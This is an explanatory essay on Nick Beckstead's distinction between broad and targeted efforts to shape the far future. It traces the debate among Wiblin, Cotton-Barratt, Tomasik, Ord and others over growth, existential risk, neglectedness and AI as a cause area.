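# Broad and Targeted Ways of Shaping the Far Future: Nick Beckstead's Distinction

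## What Beckstead distinguished, and why

A person who wants the distant future to go well can take a broad or a targeted approach. Broad work, such as improving education, science or government, does good through many effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid strike. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew this distinction in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) while defending the larger claim that what matters most about human action today is its effect on the coming millions, billions and trillions of years.

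Beckstead wrote the work as his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University. He then did research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014. He later headed another grantmaker, the Future Fund, before turning to AI policy and founding the Secure AI Project. He was leading the project as of February 2025, according to his *About Me* page.

Philosophers now call his larger claim strong longtermism, and Greaves and Tarsney cite the opening pages of his dissertation for it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Longtermism itself is the milder view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most of the debate about broad and targeted work has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

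### The argument for shaping the far future

Beckstead's argument has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) is astronomically great.
3. Some things that humanity could do would, in expectation, alter the course of its descendants' development by more than a ridiculously small amount.
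4. If the future is worth that much and people can alter it by that much, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for that course.
5. Therefore, that is what matters most.

An action would satisfy the third step even if it made the future only one millionth better in expectation. In a future of a billion equally good years, that improvement would be worth a thousand years.

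Most of the philosophical argument is in the fourth step. Beckstead divides history into long periods, for instance of a thousand years, and makes four assumptions about their value. First, a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens. Second, how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. Third, it does not depend on when the period occurs. Fourth, an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Someone who accepts all four can estimate the value of a long future by adding up the values of its periods, and will then place a very high value on even a small increase in the chance of that future.

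Critics can reject Beckstead's argument at several points. Some hold a person-affecting view, on which failing to create happy people is no loss because nobody exists to suffer it. Others hold that after enough good centuries, further ones count for less. Beckstead gives each objection a chapter and argues that both lead to conclusions harder to accept than his own; on a strict person-affecting view, for instance, human extinction would hardly matter except for its effect on people already alive. His own assumptions also lead to a problem he calls fanaticism, and he admits that he has no solution to it. If there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one.

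Beckstead claimed only that the conclusion might well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. The conclusion concerns only good and bad consequences. He set aside questions of justice, special obligations, and how much the present generation should have to sacrifice.

### How an action reaches the future

The five steps include no guidance on what to do, so Beckstead needed terms for the ways present actions have later effects.

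Suppose someone cures a child's blindness. The child's better life is a proximate benefit, meaning a fairly short-run and predictable one, and people usually count only this benefit. But the child may also grow up to earn more, the parents will have more free time, and the school will spend less on the child's education. Each of these changes affects other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these ripple effects, and if they continue long enough, they may outweigh the benefit to the child. He points out that economists already assume something similar when they discount future benefits, because they expect early gains to compound.

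Ripple effects can change how fast the world develops or where it ends up. Beckstead pictures the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs, each showing how some large-scale feature of the world, such as wealth, technology or happiness, changes over time. Speeding up development moves the world along the same curves more quickly, while a trajectory change has a lasting effect on their shape.

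Beckstead's example of speeding up development is the light bulb. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented it, someone else would have done so later, so the invention brought proximate benefits and hastened development without changing its direction. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else. It still affects what the government does, and now that it exists in its legal setting, it is hard to change.

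Trajectory changes vary greatly in size. The largest include avoiding an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values would be a small trajectory change, provided those values persisted.

The size of a trajectory change affects how specifically people can plan for it. Beckstead thought it reasonable to ask in detail which existential risks are largest and what would reduce each of them. For smaller trajectory changes he thought specific guesses much less useful, since nobody could have predicted the lasting ripple effects of the life of Jesus. Even when the US Constitution was being framed, and the decision clearly could have lasting effects, it would have been hard to specify in advance which measures to take. He therefore suggested working indirectly, through education,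 science, moral upbringing or the political system, hoping for many small, unplanned improvements.

### From asteroids to schools

The distinction between broad and targeted work comes from this difference. In the dissertation, broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted ones aim at more specific effects on the far future or at a fairly narrow class of good ripple effects. Beckstead treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Improving education for talented young people is at the broad end, stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between.

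How much the five-step argument changes in practice depends on where the best opportunities lie on that spectrum. People mostly judge good works by their proximate benefits. Anyone who accepts the argument but keeps judging this way is in effect assuming that the ripple effects of everyday good works do more for the far future than the best targeted attempts could. If that assumption is right, a donor who has never thought about the far future may be doing roughly the right thing, but if the best opportunities are highly targeted, ordinary standards will direct money and effort to the wrong places.

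Priorities could shift even among broad approaches. Beckstead believed that reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms has very little effect on the far future, so he ranked it lower against other causes than he had before. More contentiously, he found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He had no measurements of these ripple effects. He seems to have been more guarded in an online lecture hosted by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in August 2013. According to GCRI's account, *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, he said that making a person happier in a rich country may have larger environmental, technological and political consequences, "whether you think they are positive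 or negative".

Beckstead wrote in 2013 that no one knew where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie, and that as far as he could tell no one, including himself, was seriously investigating the question. That July, in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser published as *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he regretted that his dissertation said so little about what altruists should do differently, and explained that he had feared complaints that such material "isn't philosophy". He proposed, among other research, studying the unprecedented challenges that civilization had met in the past to find out what had helped it cope. By 2017 he had moved towards the targeted end of the spectrum.

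### Three versions of the distinction

Beckstead did not always draw the distinction in the same way. In his dissertation, it depends on whether the person acting has a particular far-future effect in mind or relies on effects that cannot be predicted.

Two months later, in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk at a weekend retreat of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Beckstead (2013) contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges and opportunities with work that increases humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. Such capacity might include the factors he named in the interview with Muehlhauser: how well placed people are to cooperate, how intelligent they are, and how good their tools, access to information and motives are.

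The third version comes from Robert Wiblin's 2017 interview, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. Beckstead described the targeted strategy as a bet on a specific problem or kind of outcome, and the broad one as work that might help in many types of outcome, including ones nobody has thought of. His example of targeted work was a plan for how society should respond to powerful AI. For broad work, he imagined governments and pundits making precise forecasts and being held accountable for them, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock has urged. Beckstead replied "Yeah, pretty much" when Wiblin suggested that the difference was between being useful in one scenario and being useful in many.

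All three versions lead to the same classification for schools and asteroids, but they differ on an attempt to prevent war between great powers. By the dissertation's test, the work is targeted, because the person pursuing it can say exactly which catastrophe it is meant to avert. Under the wording of the talk, it could be either, since such a war would be a pivotal challenge in its own right, but states at peace are also better able to cooperate on everything else. By the test of scenarios, it looks broad, because peace would help whether the next great danger turned out to be a pandemic, a new weapon or something nobody has imagined.

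Published classifications of such work differ as well. *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (Wiblin, 2015) listed trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan among the "narrower" interventions. *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (Wiblin, 2016) recommended promoting peace alongside targeted work on existential risk, not as part of it. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives promoting peace as its example of a broad intervention. Stopping one war is a smaller aim than promoting peace in general, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

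### Paths and steps

Wiblin wrote the 2015 post because he thought people were using two words for half a dozen distinctions. A "broad" intervention might mean one with a short chain of causes between the action and the good it does, one with many separate chains, one that works in a wide variety of futures, or one with few weak links. The other distinctions are whether the weakest link comes early or late, and whether the plan starts with few routes and then opens out or starts with many and then narrows. Working in a wide variety of futures matches Beckstead's 2017 version, but nothing on the list matches the test of foresight in his dissertation.

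Preventing a war resembles the last item on Wiblin's list, lobbying for a change in education policy. He observed that such lobbying has a bottleneck at the passing of the law, after which there may be many paths to a good result. The benefits of preventing a war also all depend on one event, and once that event is secure, they spread in many directions.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Comment on 'What is a "broad intervention"'*, reduced the confusion to two questions. He used "broad" versus "narrow" (or "targeted") to describe how many causal paths lead from an action to its intended effect, and "indirect" versus "direct" to describe how many steps lie along the way. The two answers can combine in four ways.

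| | Few steps (direct) | Many steps (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Few paths (targeted)** | Deflecting an asteroid that is on course for the Earth | Answering one technical question about AI, in the hope that developers will use the answer |
| **Many paths (broad)** | Stocking refuges to help survivors rebuild after any catastrophe | Promoting peace between states |

Only the placement of peace follows a published source, the EA Forum entry. The other placements depend on how finely one divides a chain into steps. Wiblin's rule of thumb was to count something as a step only if it was less than 99 per cent likely to happen, though he conceded that this still leaves room for arbitrary choices. An intervention's placement also depends on the goal. Wiblin counted a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria as broader because he took its goal to be general human empowerment. The EA Forum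 entry uses bed nets as its model of a narrow intervention, since the goal there is to save lives and the nets do so only by keeping mosquitoes off people.

Cotton-Barratt was "particularly suspicious" of plans with one path and many steps, those in the top right of the table, because a mistake in the reasoning at any stage could make the whole plan fail. If a plan has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance of success. With three such paths to the same goal, the chance that at least one works rises to about 72 per cent if they fail independently.

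However, paths that share a step are not independent. Wiblin gave the example of a plan with many ways of improving humanity's forecasting. If better forecasting turned out to do harm, having many ways to achieve it would not help. He also noted that a large enough payoff can make up for relying on a single chain of steps. A plan with half the chance of success needs twice the payoff to have the same expected value.

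Cotton-Barratt expected the two dimensions to be somewhat correlated, since an indirect plan has more opportunities to branch out. He thought indirect plans were typically more speculative and broad plans were often more robust. He also thought that direct, targeted plans were easier to evaluate, so people should normally demand stronger evidence for them than for broad plans, for which the same evidence might be prohibitively expensive to obtain.

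## The case for broad work

Broad work can succeed even if nobody correctly predicts which problem will matter most. Its defenders think such predictions are usually wrong, and several illustrate this by imagining people in earlier centuries who wanted to help the future.

### Helping the future from the past

Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides that people in the future should have the best possible long-distance communication. This person has almost no idea how a telephone would work, so trying to design one would achieve nothing. Beckstead thought it would make more sense to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and leave the inventing to better-equipped generations.

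The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes this passage as historical support for broad work. Beckstead wrote it for a different purpose, in his discussion of fanaticism. He suggested that people who cared above all about infinitely good outcomes might not have to behave strangely, because they could help humanity survive and flourish, and leave it to far more capable descendants to find out whether infinite goods are possible. His analogy with the telephone holds only if future people will want the thing and be vastly better at producing it, and if there is no very effective way of working on it now.

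Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applied the same idea to altruism in general. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he imagined an effective altruist in 1800, who would know nothing of game theory or computation and very little of modern economics or biology. This person would almost certainly choose the wrong issue to work on, but might guess that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions for mutually beneficial cooperation would matter. Tomasik doubted that people today could do much better at naming a specific problem more than a few decades ahead.

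Tomasik also distrusted specific plans because each new consideration can reverse whether they seem good or bad. Seat belts save lives, but the survivors eat meat, which means more suffering for farm animals. Safer cars also encourage driving, and the extra parking lots leave less room for wild animals, many of which would have led short and painful lives. But more driving also warms the climate, which may make politics less stable. Tomasik therefore preferred work that seems likely to help in many scenarios. He argued that such work may have higher expected value as well as lower risk, because a concrete action that is about as likely to do harm as good has an expected value close to zero.

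The essayist Gwern Branwen put the idea more comically in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (2014), which the EA Forum entry also quotes. In the example, an Englishman in 1500 concludes that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task possible, so he spends his life on worthless research into the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could have made a small but real contribution by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because growth eventually paid for vaccines, space programmes and serious work on existential risk.

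All three stories rest on the premise that people in the past could not have named the right specific problem but could have named good general ones. The first half of that premise is easy to accept. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar point in 1973, when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

The second half depends more on hindsight. Branwen's Englishman should have supported growth and science, but Tomasik left economic growth and technology off his list of safe bets because he was unsure whether faster technological progress is good. Even looking back from the 2010s, the two authors disagreed about which general causes were safe, so someone choosing in 1500 would have found it harder still. A man who thought the Devil was the main threat to humanity might well have chosen piety as the best cause.

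The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the comparison with earlier centuries may also mislead, because the largest existential risks now come from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. Tomasik himself granted that anyone who could identify a specific area with decent precision would have high leverage.

Beckstead's conditions raise a related difficulty. Later generations can invent the telephone, but they cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before they are born. In the slides of his July 2013 talk, which Tomasik quotes, Beckstead compared helping future people with their specific challenges to helping a foreign country without visiting it or talking to anyone who had been there recently. He added that only the present generation can work on some problems, such as climate change, but that this was less clear for risks from future technology.

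Tomasik saw another danger in leaving the hard questions to future people. He thought they would probably be intelligent but might not care about the same things, so he wanted to pass on values, at least in outline, as well as knowledge.

### Small changes that last

Values are also central to Beckstead's other argument for broad work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that, because the future is so valuable, altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Beckstead agreed about the future's value but thought the rule didn't follow from it. A lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better without averting any catastrophe. Preventing extinction would be worth more, but a small trajectory change might be much easier to bring about.

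A project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of making the entire future a thousandth better has an expected benefit of one hundred-thousandth of the future's value, about the same as cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Beckstead saw no clear reason to expect existential risks to deserve more attention than other trajectory changes, so he proposed the more general rule of producing good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones. His post *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, dated 27 May 2013 on the EA Forum, discusses the same reasoning. "Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's phrase for the immense value that humanity loses if it fails to use the resources of space.

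Beckstead accepted that later generations could usually correct whatever is wrong with the world they inherit, but he gave two exceptions. If values have changed, later people may not consider it a problem, and if a standard has become entrenched, replacing it may not be worth the effort. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of entrenchment. The layout happened to suit typewriters, many people learned it, and switching became hard. Beckstead's argument depends on effects that last far longer than a keyboard layout, and whether broad work has such effects is a separate dispute.

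Beckstead's case that small trajectory changes are important is stronger than his suggestion that we produce them indirectly, for instance through schools. Unplanned changes can be bad as well as good, so the suggestion works only if better education or science makes the good ones more common or larger. Beckstead thought this was plausible but did not try to show it.

Some lasting changes other than averting an existential catastrophe may also come about directly. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, also rejects Bostrom's rule, partly because this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources. If that is right, Beckstead was correct about the importance of such changes, but some of them would suit targeted work, because people could prepare for the decisions that settle them.

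### The value of a year's progress

Broad work may also change the risk of extinction itself, and Beckstead tried to estimate by how much. He put the chance that humanity survives for a billion years at no less than 1 per cent, and the chance that it then lasts for 100 trillion years at no less than 1 per cent again. Multiplying these figures gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years:

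0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years of civilization. Beckstead compared this with making the present century go twice as well worldwide, which would be worth about one extra century. He thought humanity as a whole could reduce the risk by that much, since it had already tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, reduced its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance.

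Beckstead thought realistic efforts to speed up development might bring progress forward by decades at best, which is little compared with 10,000 years. But faster development also has ripple effects on extinction risk, which he illustrated with nuclear war. He supposed a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next hundred years, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war causes human extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then one in a million. If humanity got through the same period in 99 years, and the risk of war fell by a hundredth as a result, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. Multiplied by 10 billion years, that is 100 expected years from speeding up development by one year.

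The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The first two rows of the table below are Beckstead's own, and the other two apply his method to different cases.

| Change | Cut in extinction risk | Expected years added |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting extinction risk directly | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| Speeding up development by a year, on Beckstead's figures for nuclear war | 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| The same, with each of the three probabilities at 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
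| Completing a defence against 10-km asteroids a year sooner | 1 in 100 million | 100 |

The asteroid row uses Beckstead's figure of one such impact in a million centuries and assumes that every impact would cause extinction. It represents another of his examples, in which general technological progress allowed astronomers to start tracking asteroids sooner.

The argument depends more on two assumptions than on the exact probabilities. The first is that the future will be very long. If humanity could expect only a million more years, speeding up progress by a year would add a hundredth of a year through its effect on nuclear war, much less than the value of having the progress a year sooner. The second is that danger accumulates with time and a much safer period lies ahead, so reaching that period a year sooner removes a year of danger. If the danger came instead from developing particular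 weapons, and humanity had to develop them all anyway, arriving sooner would not reduce it.

The figures also compare effects but not costs, so a donor can't tell from them whether it is easier to bring the whole world's progress forward by a year or to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

Beckstead called the nuclear-war calculation speculative. He accepted that someone else's rough calculation might show a one-year speed-up losing 100 expected years, but he thought it unlikely that the good and bad effects would cancel out. The calculation therefore supports his claim that ordinary actions may matter greatly to the far future. It does not establish that those actions do good, which anyone recommending more of them as broad work also has to show.

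### Whether faster growth is safer

Economic growth is the most developed test case for that question. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that societies should seek the highest rate of growth they can sustain, within limits set by human rights, because growth compounds. In a century, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year becomes about 7 times as large, while one growing at 3 per cent becomes about 19 times as large. To anyone who cares about later generations as much as the present one, few other policies seem as valuable.

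In a 2017 interview with Wiblin, Beckstead discussed whether faster growth makes for a better future. He objected to Cowen's emphasis on growth, arguing that where progress levels off matters more than how soon. Growth cannot compound forever. At 2 per cent a year, an economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If wealth and technology eventually reach a plateau, getting there ten years early gains ten years out of a possible 10 billion, while making the plateau a millionth better is worth the equivalent of 10,000 years.

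Cowen specifies "sustainable" growth, so growth that ends in catastrophe would fail his test. That narrows the disagreement to whether growth today makes a good plateau more likely.

Wiblin pointed out in his 2016 talk that growth also empowers harmful activity. Beckstead had conceded a similar point in his slides about broad approaches in general, especially those that increase people's capabilities and information, and to a lesser extent those that improve coordination or motives. For this reason, Tomasik favoured promoting wisdom and compromise ahead of economic and technological growth.

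Beckstead nevertheless thought faster growth was very likely good. He cited the economist Benjamin Friedman's finding that rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic, and he noted that faster technological progress also speeds up countermeasures. Tomasik accepted these benefits but thought it was unresolved whether they outpace the dangers.

Whether faster progress makes the world safer depends largely on the kind of risk. Some risks continue each year that the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as when hostile states hold nuclear weapons, and faster progress can shorten that period. Other risks come from new technologies, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for them.

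*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the speed of technological progress affects the risk of existential catastrophe. In its simplest model, the chance of catastrophe in any year depends on the level of technology. If that chance is plotted over time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of never suffering such a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ. Faster progress reduces the area because civilization spends less time at each level of technology. If the area is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make the area finite and long-term survival possible. Halting progress does not help in this model, because it keeps the annual risk at its present level, and any constant risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe.

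The simple model gives no reason to expect the risk to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a planner who can give up consumption for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, and the planner tolerates risk. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. In their model, risk rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve because pollution follows a similar path as countries develop.

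The main condition is that the value of one more unit of consumption must fall by more than half each time consumption doubles. Otherwise the planner never buys enough safety, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. It must also be possible to use the gains from new technology to make the world safer without reducing consumption.

In an illustrative simulation with a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Each year of progress has about 70,000 times the effect Beckstead calculated, mostly because his nuclear example started with a risk of only one in 100 million a year.

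Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed that all technologies advance together. They noted that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. So even if growth lowers risk, choosing what to speed up may lower it further, and making that choice is a step towards targeted work.

The planner is a strong assumption too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the result on the condition that nothing, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from spending more on safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and that real societies may not behave optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model withstands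 his criticism. That model makes risk depend directly on technology, but the Kuznets curve still requires policy that responds reasonably well to danger.

They found that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on risks from developing new technology. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed, one-time risk, inventing faster only brings the same risks forward. In that case, stopping before the worst inventions would be safer. If developing several dangerous inventions at once makes each more dangerous, acceleration increases the total risk.

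Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, concluded that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, people do not have to choose between prosperity and safety. This is a good argument against stagnation, but it supports speeding up growth today only if current growth is below that rate.

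### Lives in rich and poor countries

The same uncertainty affects the dissertation's most contentious inference, that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country. Beckstead hedged this inference, writing that ripple effects in poor countries "may" be significantly smaller, that the conclusion "now seems more plausible to me", and that it held only if other things were equal.

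Other things are rarely equal, because saving a life usually costs much less in a poor country. If saving a life in a rich country did ten times as much good but cost a hundred times as much, a given donation would still do ten times as much good in the poor country. Beckstead compared lives, not donations, so his inference does not by itself show that donors should move their money.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), the philosopher Émile P. Torres attacked the passage, objecting that many countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation, so favouring lives in rich countries would leave historical injustices unaddressed. Beckstead had excluded justice from the dissertation, and someone could accept his estimate of the consequences and still hold that justice should decide the matter. This answers a charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't tell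 a donor how to weigh consequences against justice.

A further objection follows from chapter 3 of the dissertation. The greater innovation and productivity of rich countries speed up development, but Beckstead left open whether faster development raises or lowers the risk of extinction. If it raises the risk, the same reasoning would favour saving the life in the poor country.

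## The case for targeted work

By October 2017 Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, and he told Wiblin that he increasingly favoured targeted work. His opinions had changed more than his activities. He thought his dissertation and his research at Oxford had already leaned towards the targeted end of the spectrum, while promoting effective altruism fell somewhere in the middle.

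### Beckstead's change of mind

His main reason was AI. As a graduate student he had found it "a bit crazy" to stake much of his life on a small chance of doing enormous good, and he hadn't yet looked closely at the claims about AI and space colonisation. For a while he also suspected that people who knew more had a "secret argument" that AI was less important than it seemed. By 2017 he had followed years of debate without hearing one, and parts of his own view had held up better than he expected.

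He also thought that broad goals already had many backers. Company owners, for instance, contribute to economic growth by trying to make their companies succeed.

Beckstead concluded from this that the more confident people are in a specific picture of the future, the more sense it makes for them to do targeted work. Those who think nobody can plan for technologies more than five or ten years away should work broadly. Targeted work doesn't require certainty, and Beckstead himself claimed only that people could anticipate some possibilities well enough to prepare for them.

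The rule requires some confidence in the remedy as well as in the prediction. Suppose a broad project would do the same good in every scenario, while a targeted one would do 20 times as much good, but only in one scenario. The targeted project has the higher expected value if that scenario is more than 5 per cent likely. But if the targeted project has a one-in-ten chance of working when the scenario arrives, the scenario must be more than 50 per cent likely.

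The missing rebuttal is weaker evidence than the rest of Beckstead's account, because experts often don't bother to refute a worry they think is silly, and many of the people around him shared this worry. The debate also continued after 2017. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI turn out to be weak.

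Beckstead still saw value in broad work. He agreed with Wiblin that better moral values were a fairly safe bet, and added wisdom, forecasting and well-functioning bureaucracies to the list. He called it "plausible" that good institutions in powerful countries matter most. He thought the disagreement was one of degree, over questions such as how large the specific risks are and how much people can reduce them.

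### Dangers that earlier centuries did not face

Chapter 6 of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains two arguments for targeted work. In one, Ord replies to the thought experiments about altruists in 1500 and 1800 by arguing that targeted work can achieve far more today than it could have then, because the main dangers now come from newer technologies.

Ord gave some of the figures behind this in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord thinks it can't be much above one in 10,000 per century. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, more than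 1,600 times that, including one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. The AI figure combines a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future.

Ord's estimate of natural risk rests on humanity's long survival record, but his other estimates are his own judgements. The estimates also leave room for broad work, because they include unknown risks, which nobody can target. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then head of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalled that unknown risks came second or third on Ord's list.

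Ord also guessed that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. A tenth of his one-in-six estimate for total risk is about 1.7 per cent, more than he attributes to most of the specific dangers in his book. Promoting peace is the standard example of broad work, so on Ord's figures some broad work could reduce existential risk substantially.

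Sarah Weiler and three co-authors posted a critique of the chapter to the EA Forum in June 2022. They objected that Ord had estimated the size of each risk but hardly tried to estimate how much anyone could do about it. They suspected that work on AI might be especially hard to do well, because nobody could describe precisely how a disaster would unfold. They also thought the probabilities were too uncertain to justify spending large sums on specific targeted projects, since they knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

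Weiler and her co-authors suggested making humanity more resilient to disasters of every kind. That would mean securing food, water, medicine and shelter for survivors, and preserving the knowledge and materials they would need to rebuild. Once resilience reached an acceptable level, money could go to specific risks.

Building resilience doesn't require predicting which disaster will come, but it helps only if the disaster leaves survivors. Stored food would be very useful after a nuclear war but perhaps useless after a takeover by hostile AI. So even someone who chooses resilience needs a rough idea of which dangers are most likely.

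### What neglectedness is worth

Ord's other argument is that targeted work is more neglected, meaning that it already receives fewer resources. According to the EA Forum's entry on broad and narrow interventions, he says broad work gets tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work. People can disagree a good deal about the merits of the two approaches and still conclude that the next dollar should go to targeted work.

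This reasoning uses a formula from 80,000 Hours, which *Against neglectedness* sets out before criticising it. The value of an extra dollar is the product of three quantities:

- scale, the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem;
- solvability, the percentage of the problem solved by a 1 per cent increase in resources;
- neglectedness, the percentage by which one more dollar increases resources.

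Suppose targeted work receives $100 million a year and broad work receives 10,000 times as much, or $1 trillion. An extra $1 million increases targeted spending by 1 per cent and broad spending by 0.0001 per cent. If the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what each kind of work already receives, broad work is a better use of the extra $1 million only if a 1 per cent increase in all broad spending, which would cost $10 billion, would do more than 10,000 times as much for the far future as a 1 per cent increase in targeted spending.

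The $100 million is invented, but it is the right order of magnitude for AI safety funding a few years ago. Longview, which advises philanthropists, estimated that a tenfold increase in funding for safe and beneficial AI would cost $1.5 billion. That implies existing funding of about $150 million if the $1.5 billion is the new total, or $167 million if it is only the increase. In the same list, Longview put the cost of clean water and sanitation for everyone at $1.22 trillion. A tenfold increase in targeted funding would cut the ratio in the illustration from 10,000 to 1,000, so Ord's argument weakens as donors fund more targeted work.

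The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square root of existing spending, broad work needs to be only 100 times as promising. If returns do not diminish, it only needs to be more promising by some margin. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list that Weiler and her co-authors attached to their critique, includes the question of whether work on existential risks has diminishing returns at all. They also doubted that money is a good measure of neglectedness. If two pandemic projects each cost $1 million, then on Ord's measure both make the problem less neglected by the same amount, even if one achieves far more.

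Returns may not even change smoothly. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that effective altruists often wrongly assume they do. If donors raise only half the money for a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid, they can't deflect it at all. In such cases, a small donation to a neglected field may do little good because the field is still too far from having enough money. A donor who doesn't know how much is enough can still count the small chance that their donation will complete the funding, but that chance isn't necessarily higher where spending is low.

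A more basic difficulty is that people do very little broad spending for the sake of the far future. Parents pay for schools to help their own children, and governments fund research for health, defence and prosperity. Their motives don't reduce the ripple effects, so Ord is right to count the money. But few people have looked for the schools or research programmes that would most help later generations, so some excellent ones may have almost no funding.

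*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* notes that effective altruism began by picking out the best projects from a mass of ineffective ones in global health and poverty, and suggests doing the same in public policy and climate change. Suppose a project to improve government forecasting receives $1 million a year while AI safety receives $150 million. Neglectedness then favours the broad project by 150 to one, regardless of how much the world spends on government as a whole.

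Within effective altruism, broad work may have been the neglected kind. Todd said in 2020 that many longtermists would think it reasonable to give broad work about 10 per cent of the movement's resources, but that it was getting much less than a couple of per cent of the people or money. He was speaking off the cuff, and he defined broad work as preparing for important moments in the next few decades that nobody can yet identify, which does not obviously include schools or economic growth.

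Neglectedness is also only one of the three quantities in the formula. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that researchers often give it too much weight because it is the easiest to estimate. The paper adds that the formula suits an individual deciding where to add effort but not a whole research community, because crowded problems would soon become neglected if everyone abandoned them.

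Ord's ratio is therefore a good reason not to donate to a typical school if the goal is to help the far future. But choosing between a particular broad project and a particular targeted one requires separate estimates for each.

### Whether influence on the future passes through AI

Some people think one technology could make targeted work the better choice regardless of the funding ratio. In an online discussion of Beckstead's 2013 post on astronomical waste, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, was largely inevitable. He argued that such AI could preserve or overturn what earlier generations left behind, so almost all of anyone's influence on the far future would come through its effects on how that AI develops.

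Someone had told Muehlhauser that donations to a malaria charity might, through ripple effects, do more for the development of superintelligence than AI research would. He found this implausible, but he admitted that people poorly understood ripple effects, including those of his own institute's research.

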